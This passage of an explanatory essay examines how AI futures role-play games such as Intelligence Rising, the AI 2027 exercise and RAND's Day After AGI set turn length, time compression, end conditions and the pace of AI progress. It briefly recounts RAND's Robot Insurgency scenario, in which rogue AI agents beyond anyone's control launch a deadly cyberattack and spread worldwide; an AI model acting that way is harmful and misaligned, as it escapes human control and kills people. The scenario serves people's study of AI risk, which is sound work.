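# Turn length, time compression and end conditions in AI futures games

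## How an AI futures game is played and how it keeps time

An AI futures game is a role-play exercise in which people act out several years of AI development in a few hours. Players represent governments or AI companies, and in some games someone plays the AI. A facilitator runs the session, decides the results of the players' actions and tells them how the world has changed. Examples are Intelligence Rising, which grew out of a role-play that researchers in Oxford and Cambridge first tried in 2017, and the exercise run by the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario AI 2027.

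AI futures games descend from military wargaming, which took its modern form in Prussia in the 1820s (UK Ministry of Defence, *Wargaming Handbook*, 2017). A wargame doesn't have to involve a war, since NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* defines it as a representation of conflict or competition in which "people make decisions and respond to the consequences of those decisions". *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) argues that the method suits AI because the outcome depends on how several powerful actors react to one another, and because the changes may be large. When only small changes are expected, a forecaster can simply extend the trend.

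NATO Allied Command Transformation warns that games of this kind produce possible outcomes, not predictions, and that other kinds of analysis then have to test those outcomes. Anyone given a scenario from such a game therefore has to ask what went into it, and a large part of that is how the game kept time.

### One turn from start to finish

Teams play in turns, which some games call rounds or moves. For example, four teams might play the governments of the United States and China and one AI company from each country, in a turn that covers 2029 and 2030.

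The turn opens with a briefing in which the facilitator describes the world at the start of 2029: what AI can do, which company leads, who has signed agreements with whom, and which problems are unresolved. The teams then negotiate, walking over to one another's tables to offer deals and make threats. Much of what they promise is untrue. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising and reports that players were duplicitous in most of them.

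After the discussion, each team chooses a few actions without knowing what the others have chosen. Intelligence Rising allows each team two policy actions a turn, plus a decision about where to put its researchers, so that attention becomes scarce. If a team also wants an action to stay hidden afterwards, the facilitator resolves it privately, and the other teams may not learn of it until the game is over.

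The facilitator now resolves all the teams' actions at once. An American export ban, a Chinese cyberattack and a company's new model all fall within the same two years, and no team can revise its action after seeing another's. The only order events have within the turn is the one the facilitator gives them when describing what happened.

Adjudication is deciding what follows from the players' actions, and the UK Ministry of Defence lists four ways to do it. In free adjudication, the adjudicators use their own judgment. In rigid adjudication, they apply rules and data fixed in advance. In semi-rigid adjudication, they start from the rules but can overrule them. In consensual adjudication, the players and adjudicators agree on the result. The choice affects the pace of play. According to Wargame Developments, a society of hobby wargamers, nineteenth-century umpires turned from rules to judgment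 because working through the rules took too long.

Another reason AI futures games rely heavily on judgment is that nobody has a tested table of results for nationalising an AI company. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that their facilitators differed over how to resolve that move, and that the stories their game produces depend on what the facilitator knows.

Organisers can also introduce events that no player caused, known as injects, such as the theft of a model, a stock market crash or a breakthrough at an outside laboratory. Injects let organisers put pressure on players with more control than they would have over a live opponent.

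Finally, the facilitator narrates the new state of the world. The date is now January 2031, and the narration is also the briefing for the next turn. After the last turn, the players and facilitator hold a debrief. The facilitator reveals whatever stayed hidden, and the players say what surprised them and which rulings they dispute.

### Seminar games, matrix games and tabletop exercises

A seminar game is a structured argument among people who know the subject. The facilitator puts them in a situation, they say what they would do, the group works out what would probably follow, and play moves on. In their handbooks, the UK Ministry of Defence expects fairly free adjudication, while NATO Allied Command Transformation expects no formal adjudication. Either way, participants have to face the consequences of their decisions, which they don't have to do in an ordinary meeting. The wargamers Peter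 Perla and Raymond Barrett, quoted in the Naval Postgraduate School's *Sources in Print*, observed in 1985 that seminar games usually have moves of varying length and so treat some periods of a war in more detail than others.

In a matrix game, players argue for what they want to happen. In the format Chris Engle published in 1992, a player states an action, its intended result and up to three reasons why the action should produce that result. A player running a government might propose cutting off a rival's supply of AI chips to delay the rival's next model by a year, arguing that the rival has no factories of its own, holds only a small stock and has few friends who would smuggle chips to it. Other players may object. The umpire, or sometimes the group, then sets the odds, and someone rolls a die. The UK Ministry of Defence recommends limiting the time for each debate so that the game gets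 through enough actions and counter-actions for players to face the consequences of their decisions.

"Tabletop exercise" is a looser term. Gruetzemacher and colleagues place it between a decision game and a full-scale wargame. A decision game takes an hour or two and mostly consists of asking people what they would do and why. A full-scale wargame runs for days and can take a year or longer to prepare. A tabletop exercise is often small enough for one facilitator to run alone. They classify Intelligence Rising as a tabletop exercise.

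These labels overlap, since a tabletop exercise can settle its hard cases by matrix argument and talk through the rest. NATO Allied Command Transformation holds that most attempts to sort games into types sort them by their method of adjudication. None of the labels indicates how long a turn lasts. The UK Ministry of Defence treats turn length as a separate choice, ranging from real time to cycles of months or even years.

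### The four time settings

"How long is the game?" can mean four different things.

Game time per turn is how much time passes in the game's world during one turn. Session time per turn is how many real minutes the players spend on it. The end condition is whatever stops play: the last planned turn, the end of the time set aside for the session, a victory, a disaster, or AI crossing some threshold.

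In *Wargaming Strategic Linkage*, a study for the US Naval War College, Perla and Markowitz (2009) treat a move as one tick of the game clock, which can stand for minutes or months. They say that what players can do in one tick should resemble what real commanders could do in the same time. The same test applies to AI games. If a government gets two actions in a two-year turn, the designer is assuming that a real government makes roughly two big decisions in two years.

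Detailed games take a long time to play. Perla and Markowitz work through the case of a 90-day war in which each day takes at least an hour to play, for a total of at least 90 hours. The compression ratio, meaning game time divided by session time, is then at most 24 to 1. Five years of AI development at the same ratio would take more than 1,800 hours, or some 45 working weeks. AI futures games fit into an afternoon because they compress time far more, as two invented games show. The technology tree in Game B is a chart of AI advances that shows which ones players must reach before others.

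| | Game A | Game B |
|---|---|---|
| Game time per turn | 2 years | 2 months |
| Session time per turn | 40 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Number of turns | 6 | at most 6 |
| End condition | the sixth turn is over | AI reaches the top of the technology tree, or four hours have passed |
| Game time covered | 12 years | at most 1 year |
| Compression ratio | about 26,000 to 1 | about 2,200 to 1 |

Game A and Game B look alike to an observer and both run in 40-minute turns, but an hour of play covers three years in Game A and three months in Game B.

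Real games differ in much the same way. Avin and colleagues describe sessions of four to eight turns, each worth one or two years, so a game covers 4 to 16 years. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, a listing for a session of the AI Futures exercise, advertises play "month by month". The sessions still take about the same amount of real time. The 43 sessions behind the study by Gruetzemacher and colleagues took almost 200 hours, or roughly four and a half hours each, and AI 2027 gives four hours for its exercise. Session length presumably depends on how long busy people will stay in a room, while designers have much more freedom to choose how much game time a session covers.

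The number of turns and the end condition are the pair people most easily confuse, because they coincide in games like Game A, but they differed in the early, freeform version of Intelligence Rising. That version typically continued until radically transformative AI emerged, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Intelligence Rising* page. The game uses that term for AI with effects comparable to those of the farming or industrial revolution. A game with that rule has no fixed number of turns, though the time booked for the session still limits its length.

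Turns also don't all have to cover the same span of time. A designer can use a fixed-interval clock, which keeps turns equal, or an event-driven clock, which moves on to the next event that requires a decision. How fast AI improves over a given stretch of game time is a further choice, which none of the four settings determines.

### Fast takeoff and discontinuity

Two kinds of rapid change make the choice of clock matter more in AI games than in most others.

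Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. It is fast if it takes months or less. Suppose that in March 2029 an AI system can do the work of a good human researcher, and that by July it far outstrips the best research institutes in the world. This four-month takeoff fills a sixth of a two-year turn in Game A, or less than seven minutes of play if the players spread their attention evenly over the turn. In Game B it fills two whole turns, and the players negotiate and make new choices in each.

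A discontinuity is a jump much larger than the preceding trend would suggest. Suppose the best AI systems score 40, 45, 50 and 55 per cent on a hard test in four successive years. On that trend, the next score would be 60. If it is 85 instead, the systems have gained 30 points in one year, which would have taken six years at the old rate.

People often treat the two as the same, but either can occur without the other. If the amount of research AI can do has doubled every month for a year, four more months at that rate will multiply it by sixteen, which is very fast but follows the trend exactly. Conversely, the leap from 55 to 85 might leave AI well short of human ability, with ten slow years to follow. A game might therefore handle one well and the other badly.

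### Two suspicions about the clock

Coarse turns may leave no room for fast change. Players act once per turn, so they learn of anything that begins and ends within a turn only when it is too late to affect it. If a takeoff lasts four months and a turn lasts two years, players can govern only what is left afterwards. This would be an awkward fault in a method that Avin and colleagues recommend for situations where large changes may come. It may not be fatal, since a facilitator who notices the problem can pause and let players act partway through the turn.

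The other suspicion is that a fixed session forces a climax. Players who know that the game stops at five o'clock have reason to do something dramatic at half past four, whatever is happening in the imagined world. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that talks held late in the game, under time pressure, usually fail to satisfy both states, and that hasty agreements often break down into conflict "in the closing minutes" of the session. According to AI 2027, most runs of the AI Futures exercise end with the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. These endings may also be realistic, since a race to build very powerful AI could grow more dangerous as somebody neared the finish. A crowded ending fits both explanations equally well, so the ending alone is not enough to tell which is right.

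The same game can be too slow to capture fast change and still reach a crisis too quickly. In the third turn of Game A, for example, AI research speeds up tenfold within four months, and the players learn of it from two sentences in the next briefing. In the sixth turn, with twenty minutes left, a team launches a cyberattack that it would have put off for a year if it had expected a seventh turn. The written scenario would then understate how fast events moved in the middle and overstate the violence at the end, and the two errors would not cancel out.

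## Choosing how much time a turn covers and how many turns to play

The game time covered is the number of turns multiplied by the game time per turn, and the playing time is the number of turns multiplied by the minutes per turn. If the session is limited to four hours, adding turns lets the game cover a longer span or move in smaller steps, but leaves fewer minutes to play each turn.

If the welcome, rules and debrief take one of the four hours, the other three hold six 30-minute turns. A game that starts in January 2027 would then end in January 2039 at two years a turn, or in July 2027 at one month a turn. Covering all twelve years in monthly steps would take 144 turns, or 72 hours of play. Fitting those turns into three hours would leave 75 seconds for each, which is about long enough to read out a short briefing.

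Extra staff don't solve the problem. In a study for the US research organisation CNA, Perla and Markowitz found that a large staff may even slow a game down, because more people have to coordinate. One of the wargamers they interviewed called this a "way the world works" problem. The Naval War College once had players spend the day in something close to real time while the staff moved the war on by several days overnight, but the staff still couldn't keep up.

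Splitting the game in two is more promising. Perla and Markowitz describe exercises in which senior players first set the aims and the rules for using force, and a second game tests how other players carry them out. An AI futures game might use one session to cover 2027 to 2039 in two-year turns and another to play the worst three months week by week, but the players in the first session couldn't react to what happens in the second.

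Shortening a session is difficult. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), a full game of Intelligence Rising takes four to five hours and an abbreviated one about three. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of its creators, told Axios that the team had spent a lot of time on a shorter version and "it just doesn't work". One reason may be that players need the rules and the debrief however short the game is. If those take an hour, cutting a four-hour session to three removes a third of the play, and cutting it to two removes two thirds.

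### The settings of five games

In Intelligence Rising, each turn covers two years, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and takes half an hour to play, according to *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a set of slides that introduces players to the game. Two years is 17,520 hours, so the compression ratio is about 35,000 to 1. According to the slides, a game has four to six turns, which would cover 8 to 12 years. The Centre reports that sessions often span 10 to 14 years, which takes five to seven turns. Seven half-hour turns would leave only 30 minutes of a four-hour session for everything else.

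Turns in the AI Futures exercise also take half an hour but cover far less game time. Steven Adler, an AI researcher who played the AI in one session, describes 30-minute rounds that each covered a few months. The listing for *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise* gives a range of one to three months. Game time therefore runs about 4,400 times as fast as real time at three months a turn, and about 1,500 times as fast at one month. Players get between 8 and 24 chances to act in the two years that one Intelligence Rising turn covers. But eight turns of three months cover only two years, and at that rate the twelve years of a long Intelligence Rising session would take 24 hours to play.

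Contrary Sim compresses time more than either of them. Contrary Research built it for a retreat, with five teams and an AI system that resolves their actions and narrates the results. Each round has a 30-second briefing and three two-minute phases: an open discussion, private talks, and the writing of orders. The timers add up to 6.5 minutes for about six months of game time, a ratio of about 40,000 to 1. The actual ratio is lower because the timers don't include the wait for results and a person decides when to move on to the next phase.

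Contrary Sim's settings are also inconsistent. Six rounds of six months make three years, but the stated span, mid-2026 to mid-2028, is two. Rounds of four months would fit, at a ratio of about 27,000 to 1. As the settings stand, a team that starts a two-year data centre project in the first round can't tell whether it will take four rounds or six.

In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal movement met in Warsaw to play a wargame about animal welfare and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. The organisers adapted it from the AI Futures exercise and played four rounds in three hours, so a round took 45 minutes at most. If each round covered one to three months, as in the original exercise, game time passed about 1,000 to 3,000 times as fast as real time.

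At the other extreme, *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on Robot Insurgency, a two-hour exercise from the think tank RAND with only two turns, set about one week of game time apart.

| Game | Game time per turn | Session time per turn | Turns | Compression ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | 2 years | about 30 minutes | 4 to 6 | about 35,000 to 1 |
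| AI Futures exercise | 1 to 3 months | about 30 minutes | at most 8 | about 1,500 to 4,400 to 1 |
| Contrary Sim | about 6 months | 6.5 minutes of timed phases | 6 | about 40,000 to 1 |
| AGI and animals wargame | unknown | at most 45 minutes | 4 | unknown |
| RAND's Robot Insurgency | 1 week between the two turns | about 1 hour | 2 | about 84 to 1 |

In Robot Insurgency, the compression ratio is a misleading average because almost all of the game week passes between turns, when nobody is playing. During a turn, the players act out a meeting of senior officials, which runs in roughly real time.

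### Three kinds of clock

A fixed-interval clock gives every turn the same amount of game time, which makes the arithmetic simplest. Players always know the date and can plan around it. If turns last two years, a chip factory that takes four years to build opens two turns after construction starts. Sessions are also easy to compare, because the third turn covers the same years in all of them. The drawback is that a quiet year gets as much playing time as a year of upheaval.

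The drawback is worse when the players represent people who decide at different speeds. Perla and Markowitz studied wargames that put national leaders, theatre commanders and tactical commanders into one game. A pilot decides in seconds, while a national leadership usually decides after several meetings and briefings. When all of them play on one continuous clock, some sit idle while others rush. AI futures games have a milder form of this problem. A company can change a training run in a day and a legislature may need a year to pass a law, yet most of these games give both the same number of actions per turn.

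Perla and Markowitz advise against a running clock for games of this kind. They recommend moves, in which every team deals with the same defined period before going on to the next. The periods can differ in length. They suggest using the six phases of conflict in American military doctrine, which run from shaping the situation beforehand to handing over to civil authorities, and spreading a busy phase over several moves.

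Within each move they recommend something close to an event-driven clock, borrowed from next-event simulation, a kind of computer model that keeps a list of coming events and jumps straight to the earliest one. In an AI game, for example, a company might begin a training run in January that will finish in May. A government orders an inspection of the company that will report in March, and a rival expects a shipment of chips in November. Nothing needs a decision in February, so the facilitator moves the clock to March and reads out the inspectors' findings. The government halts the training run, so the facilitator strikes out the May event. The company threatens to go to court in April, and April becomes the next stop.

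An event-driven clock devotes session time to decisions, but it needs rapid adjudication, as Perla and Markowitz stress. On a fixed-interval clock, the facilitator can collect everyone's actions and resolve them together once a turn. On an event-driven clock, the facilitator has to work out the consequences of each stop before moving on, because they determine when the next stop occurs. If each ruling takes ten minutes, a dozen stops take two hours, not counting time for negotiation.

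Perla and Markowitz suggest several ways to speed up the rulings. Opposing teams can plan in secret and then meet to agree on what happened, and the game's staff step in only when they can't. Simple models can replace detailed ones. Staff can also work out likely results in advance, as CNA did for a game about a humanitarian emergency at its 1995 conference. The designers guessed the main courses of action that the players, about a dozen senior officials, might choose in the first move, and worked out where each would lead. One guess was close enough that they could adjust it slightly and move the game forward several months with a believable story.

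AI futures games can borrow only some of this. Players who have launched a secret cyberattack can hardly agree on its results with the victim. Predicting players' actions is also harder when they may try anything. A facilitator could still prepare for the most likely cases, such as a government nationalising a company or thieves stealing a laboratory's model, and improvise the rest.

Skipping quiet periods can also hold players to orders they would have changed. Perla and Markowitz describe a game in which an American air force general's team ended the day by ordering continued air strikes on certain enemy positions. By the time the players returned, the controllers had moved the game ahead several weeks. The enemy had changed its line of advance towards the friendly capital, but the controllers ruled that the aircraft had spent those weeks bombing empty positions. The general would obviously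 have changed his orders, but nobody had asked him. A facilitator who wants to skip eight months of an AI race should therefore ask each team beforehand what would make it change course, or let players interrupt the skip when they hear something that would.

An event-driven clock also gives the facilitator a lot of power, because the facilitator has to choose which events call for a decision. A stolen model obviously does, but a government that relies slightly more on AI advice each month may never trigger a stop, even though the change over five years could be larger than any the theft causes. The designer also can't guarantee how much time the game will cover. Four hours of play might cover six years if the players stay calm, or six months if every decision provokes another.

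Designers can also make turns shorter as events speed up, as in the computer game *Civilization*, in which players lead a people from the ancient world into the near future. According to the blogger Shamus (2020), in *Civilization Part 2*, the first turns cover 40 years each, turns in the classical era cover 25, and turns by the modern era cover one. If every turn covered ten years, the ancient era would take 350 turns and the modern era 15. With shorter turns in later eras, the ancient era takes 75 of the 460 turns in a normal game and the modern era takes 190.

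Meanwhile each turn takes the player longer. Early on the player has only a city and a few warriors to manage, and can play a dozen turns, or 480 years, in a minute. Late in the game there are dozens of cities and armies, and a single turn often takes several minutes. If a late turn takes two minutes, the compression ratio has fallen by a factor of nearly a thousand since the start.

A designer could make each turn of an AI futures game cover less time than the one before without making the game longer to play. Six turns of 24, 12, 6, 3, 2 and 1 months cover four years, and players spend half an hour on the final month. Six equal turns would cover eight months each.

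As turns get shorter, what players can do in each one has to shrink too. Shamus calculates that an early band of warriors in *Civilization* needs about 240 years to march to a nearby camp, defeat it and walk home, because warriors cover one space a turn however long the turn is. An AI game that allows each government two actions a turn would instead end up making governments act implausibly fast. They would act once a year in the first turn of the sequence above and at a rate of 24 times a year in the last. The designer has to redefine an action as the turns shrink, so that a government can pass a law in a two-year turn but only introduce a bill or issue an emergency order in a one-month turn.

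The other difficulty is knowing when to shorten the turns. *Civilization*'s designers had the historical record to go by. A designer who schedules monthly turns for 2030 has assumed that 2030 is when things speed up. If AI stalls in 2029, the players will spend their last half hours on months in which little happens, and if the rapid change comes in 2028, it will fall within one of the long turns.

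An event works better than a date as the trigger for changing turn length. In *Jutland*, a 1967 board game about the naval war in the North Sea, players move their fleets in turns that cover hours. Perla and Markowitz explain that once the fleets meet, the turns drop to a few minutes until the battle ends or the next long turn is due. An AI game could switch from years to months when AI starts doing most of a company's research, and switch back if the teams agree on a pause. Perla and Markowitz warn that changes in clock speed confuse inexperienced players and can make them resentful, so the facilitator should announce the dates each turn covers and what an action can achieve in that time.

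### Sampling one crisis

RAND's Day After AGI exercises fit fine detail into a short session by covering a single crisis rather than a long span of time. Each exercise lasts two hours, needs no preparation and has 10 to 16 players. In the runs of the Robot Insurgency exercise, they played a committee of the National Security Council, which advises the American president.

In the first turn, a huge cyberattack has hit vehicles, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it. In the second turn, a week later, the committee learns that AI agents beyond anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading through computer systems worldwide. Across four runs, Smith and colleagues found that the players' advice depended heavily on whom they blamed. The best responses to China, to terrorists and to a rogue AI were incompatible, so the players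 badly wanted a way to identify the attacker quickly. A game with two-year turns would probably not have shown this, because the players would have learned who the attacker was long before their next decision.

Smith and colleagues chose this format because nobody can say how AGI will affect national security, only that the effects could be very large. They therefore think the American government is unlikely to deal with AGI mainly through policies made in advance. They expect it to respond to one crisis after another, and a set of short exercises can sample those crises. They set each exercise 12 to 18 months ahead and tell the players to assume that politics and technology are much as they are today, apart from what the scenario changes, so nobody has to invent ten years of intervening events.

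Smith and colleagues modelled the format on the Day After method, which RAND researchers developed before the current interest in AI. They refer readers to a 2003 RAND volume, *New Challenges, New Tools for Defense Decisionmaking*, for a fuller account. At the end of some runs, the players also ask what someone could have done beforehand to prevent or soften the crisis.

Short exercises are also easy to repeat. Four runs of Robot Insurgency take eight hours, about as long as two sessions of Intelligence Rising, and because each group faces nearly the same facts, the organisers can see which reactions recur. But the groups differed a good deal in government experience. One consisted entirely of people who were serving or had served in government, while another had a single current or former official among a dozen players. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* page reports that its AGI centre has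 run hundreds of simulations.

The format doesn't show players the consequences of their decisions. RAND writes the scenario in advance and blames rogue AI agents in the second briefing, whatever the players advised in the first turn. If they recommended a strike on China, they don't find out what China would have done next. In Gruetzemacher and colleagues' terms, this is closer to a decision game than to a tabletop exercise, although RAND calls it a tabletop exercise. The exercise also can't show whether such a crisis is likely, because nobody plays the months that lead up to it.

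Even in so short a game, players act differently depending on how much time they think they have. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in a companion report also titled *Infinite Potential*, describe six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. The players first learn that China plans to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months, and then that an American company says it has already reached AGI and wants government support. The players' advice depended on how long they believed the government had to respond. Those who thought that the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage favoured more aggressive measures, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Presumably, players are more likely to propose emergency measures of this kind when turns are a week apart, and legislation when they are two years apart.

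### What short turns do to decisions and rulings

A 30-minute turn gives players much less than 30 minutes to think, since it also includes the briefing and the results. The slides for Intelligence Rising allow ten minutes for the first round of decisions, in which players get into character, agree on a strategy, choose two actions and decide what their researchers will work on. Those ten minutes cover two years of policy, a ratio of about 105,000 to 1. In Contrary Sim, each team has two minutes for private talks with four other teams, or 30 seconds per conversation if it speaks to all of them.

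Players short of time make mistakes that real governments would probably catch. In one online session of Intelligence Rising, according to the players, the United States and China were negotiating an agreement to limit AI research. The American player hurriedly asked for an amended draft. The Chinese player left out a line in which China promised not to hack anyone, and the American, who had to sign at once to finish within the round, didn't notice. Later in the same game, a company openly began a dash for AGI after the American team had used both its actions. The American player had about two minutes to object, and didn't think of sending in the military until they had passed. The experience made him take more seriously how such mistakes could end the world. But real diplomats would have compared the two drafts line by line, and a real president would have had more than two minutes to consider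 using the military.

In a game that covers little time, slow strategies suffer more than fast ones. Executive orders and military threats dominate because they take effect within a round. The advocates in the Warsaw game found that mass campaigns and public pressure had no time to work, and some of them concluded that their movement had a rapidly closing window to influence the future. They may well be right, but a campaign that needs five years to change public opinion can't succeed in a game of four rounds of a few months each, whatever AI does in the meantime.

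The facilitator is as short of time as the players. Four teams with two actions each produce eight policy actions a turn. If the facilitator spends ten of the 30 minutes resolving them, each gets 75 seconds, and the facilitator also has to work out how they affect one another. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that ruling in real time can be hard, because players may try anything and the subject ranges from AI research to relations between great powers. In the online session with the botched agreement, the facilitator admitted afterwards that a dice roll should have decided whether the company could keep its AGI research secret, but the move had come as a surprise.

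Dice speed up rulings a little. In Intelligence Rising, the facilitator rolls several six-sided dice for an action, and a five or a six counts as a success. The dice settle whether the action worked, but the facilitator still has to invent its consequences. Contrary Sim gives both tasks to an AI system, which resolves up to 15 actions from the five teams together. This removes the human bottleneck, but the rulings are not necessarily sound, and players have only two minutes of open discussion in the next round to absorb and respond to them.

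Overruns can eliminate the last turn, when AI would have been most powerful. In the earlier example of six half-hour turns in three hours, an overrun of six minutes per turn leaves time for only five turns, so the game covers ten years instead of twelve. A facilitator who notices the delay can rush the remaining turns or merge the last two into a single four-year turn. Merging saves the ending but makes the steps coarsest where the most is probably happening. It is safer to plan for five turns and play a sixth only if time allows. The facilitator should then avoid telling players exactly how many turns there will be, since players who know which turn is the last may behave differently in it.

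### When hurry is realistic

Defenders of short turns can reply that real leaders are often rushed too. *Rehearsing the Future* treats time pressure as a basic part of a tabletop exercise, and reports that people who rehearse crises this way work better as a team and are more confident under pressure. Perla and Markowitz note that national leaders normally decide at the pace of their briefings, but that a nuclear attack would force them to decide much faster. Players who have only discussed AI policy at leisure may need to experience that pressure.

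This reply is stronger when the compression ratio is low. In Robot Insurgency, the officials must advise the president during an attack, and an hour is about what a real committee might get, so the players' hurry represents the hurry the officials would feel. In a two-year turn, players have ten minutes for work that a government would spend months on, with thousands of civil servants drafting options and pointing out errors. That hurry comes from the session's timetable, and it makes calm periods feel like emergencies.

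However, a president has many other concerns and may give AI only a few hours of personal attention in two years, so ten rushed minutes may be more realistic than they seem. The game leaves out the president's staff, but a designer can partly make up for this by giving each team a page of prepared options with the likely drawbacks of each. Players still have to choose under pressure, but they don't have to invent every policy in the same few minutes.

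Players may also learn more from a short game than its length suggests. A commenter on *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* had played both the AI Futures exercise, in a session of more than six hours, and The Endgame, a three-round game for about 40 people that took an hour and a half. The commenter thought they had "maybe" learned about as much from the short game as from the long one. Even in the longer session, as in the short one, they felt the simulation was limited by the quick rulings the game master had time for, and wished they could trust it to respond accurately to creative strategies.

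This is one player's impression, and it concerns what a player learns. A player can learn in ninety minutes that agreements between rivals are fragile, and may learn nothing much deeper in six hours. A written scenario is more demanding, because readers have to be able to follow how each decision led to the next. Gruetzemacher and colleagues observe that a game yields more detailed information the longer people spend planning and playing it, but that the detail isn't always worth it. A designer who mainly wants to teach can reasonably cut the number of turns before cutting the minutes in each one. A designer whose scenario other people will rely on should first decide how often players need to be able to change their minds, set the turn length accordingly, and accept whatever span of years the session allows.

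## Setting how fast AI improves during play

After setting the turn length, the designer has to decide how much AI improves each turn. Of two games with two-year turns, one can reach superintelligence in the second turn and the other never reach it, depending on rules the players may not see. When a game produces a fast takeoff, rules set before play usually account for most of the speed.

Designers have three main ways to set the pace of AI progress. The facilitator can decide each turn what AI can do, the players can advance through a technology tree, or the organisers can write a schedule in advance. Most games combine these methods.

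### Leaving the pace to the facilitator

For its first two years, Intelligence Rising had no fixed rules for AI research. Avin and colleagues describe an early session in which three people played the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union, and the facilitator decided how technology advanced. In the game, unemployment had reached 17.1 per cent by 2035, but a universal basic income kept most people content. Several sources had told the *New York Times* that AGI existed, and their confidence that it was safe ranged from 25 to 75 per cent. China was about to send the first 10,000 citizens to a city on Mars.

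Players have the most freedom under this method. They can slow AI by taxing or breaking up the companies, speed it up by pooling data and researchers, or cause a sudden jump with a project that nobody else thought of, if the facilitator finds the plan believable. The facilitator can also introduce a jump on their own.

Someone reading the resulting scenario may not be able to tell whether AGI arrived by 2035 because of what the three presidents did or because the facilitator expected it around then anyway. Avin and colleagues tried to keep their rulings sound by following research on AI and AI strategy. That should prevent absurd rulings, but a facilitator who knows the published forecasts will probably reproduce those forecasts. An easy precaution is to write down before the session when a few milestones would arrive if the players did nothing unusual. Readers can then see how much the players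 changed those dates.

The team behind Intelligence Rising later turned many of these rulings into rules, including those about research. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, this made sessions more consistent and reduced the expertise facilitators needed.

### The technology tree in Intelligence Rising

In the first version of the tree, each box stood for a technology, and players had to make progress on earlier boxes before starting later ones. Each technology also unlocked certain products and capabilities. Avin and colleagues found that the number of options could overwhelm players, who sometimes chose at random or took the first project that looked good enough.

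The online version is simpler. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe a tree with two lanes and four levels. One lane covers language and world-modelling (AI's ability to represent how the world works), and the other covers reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) in increasingly complex environments. Basic research at the fourth level leads to two systems that count as radically transformative AI: AGI, which in this game means an AI agent that pursues goals, and comprehensive AI services, a large collection of specialised systems that can together do what a single general system could.

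Teams advance through the tree using "talent", a number that represents their researchers and, in the online version, also their data and computing power. In the 2020 rules, a team rolls one die for each unit of talent it puts on a project. As with policy actions, a five or a six is a success. If one success completes a project, the chance of completing it with *n* units of talent is 1 − (2/3)ⁿ, because each die has a two-thirds chance of failing.

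The same rule gives a rough timetable for moving through all the levels if we also assume that each level takes one project, that a failed project has to start again, and that a team can't begin the next level until the following turn.

| Talent on each project | Chance of completing a level in one turn | Average time to complete four levels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 12 turns (24 years) |
| 3 | 70% | 5.7 turns (about 11 years) |
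| 6 | 91% | 4.4 turns (about 9 years) |
| 12 | 99% | 4.0 turns (about 8 years) |

On these assumptions, a team can't complete the fourth level before the fourth turn, eight years into the game, however much talent it has. Even then it may not have AGI. In the online session with the botched agreement, the player running Alphabet finished the research and then discovered that developing the system was a separate step. If that step needs its own turn, AGI can't arrive before the fifth turn, after ten years. Since a game lasts four to six turns, radically transformative AI can arrive only at or near the end, however hard the players race. If it appears in the last turn of several sessions, the depth of the tree is the first explanation to consider, before the players' strategies.

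Small changes to the rules can move the date by years. If only a six counted as a success, a team with three units of talent on each project would take 9.5 turns on average to get through the four levels, or 19 years instead of 11. Few players would notice that this rule had moved the story from the 2030s to the 2040s.

The tree includes some feedback from AI progress to AI research. Completing the first-level general language model, for example, earns a team another unit of talent. If a team starts with three units and gains one at every level, its average climb falls from 5.7 turns to 4.9, which saves about a year and a half. But each level still takes at least one turn, however many dice a team rolls, so this feedback can't produce a takeoff in which each advance comes much sooner than the last.

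A designer who wants to allow such a takeoff could let teams roll again immediately after completing the third level, because AI now does much of the research. A team with six units on each project that completed the third level would then have an 83 per cent chance of completing the fourth in the same turn. Players would also have a reason to fear the third level, which they don't have when every level takes at least two years.

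### How far players can change the pace of the tree

Players can speed up research by hiring. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that companies open research centres abroad and poach one another's staff, while governments offer visas to AI researchers. Hiring has limited effect once a team is well staffed. In the table, going from one unit of talent to three saves more than six turns on average, but going from six to twelve saves less than half a turn.

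Teams can't easily slow AI progress, because each must assign all of its talent every turn. A team can move researchers to safety work or to products, but it can't tell them to stop working. In the online session, the United States and China agreed to restrict capabilities research at Alphabet and Tencent, the two companies with players, and expected progress on the tree to stop. The facilitator then explained that companies without players, such as OpenAI and Sony, would carry on. The facilitator's decision about these companies settled whether a treaty between the main powers could stop AI in the game, which is also an important question in the real world.

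Force worked better in that session. When Alphabet tried to build AGI, China attacked its headquarters and servers, which left Alphabet with a single unit of talent for the decisive roll. The roll had a one-in-three chance of success, and it failed. In other sessions, players often blockade or invade Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say these actions usually slow AI progress without stopping it.

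They also report that games often go better when players pause before AGI, but that no team in their sessions held back a finished system because of immediate safety concerns, even though the facilitator almost always offered the choice. The rules partly explain this. According to the introductory slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, safely developing AGI or comprehensive AI services wins the game, while everyone loses if someone develops either with too little safety work. A team that waits may therefore see a rival win, or see a less careful rival make everyone lose. The online session comes close to an exception, because China spent years checking its system before fully deploying it, though it had already beaten its rivals by then.

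Players can do little to make AI improve faster than the trend, since even a brilliant research plan only gets them more dice. The facilitator can speed up progress by announcing that an outside laboratory has published a breakthrough. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention such independent discoveries as one reason that several companies can try for the top level at the same time.

The designers also made governments lag behind companies by default. Unless governments regulate early or invest in foresight, companies move ahead and create problems that governments must then deal with. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list constant catching up by governments among the main lessons of their sessions. That may well be true, but the sessions are weak evidence for it because the rules make it the default. The players' behaviour is somewhat better evidence, since those who ran governments could have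 acted early but usually reacted to problems that had already appeared.

### Why the designers made AI progress fast

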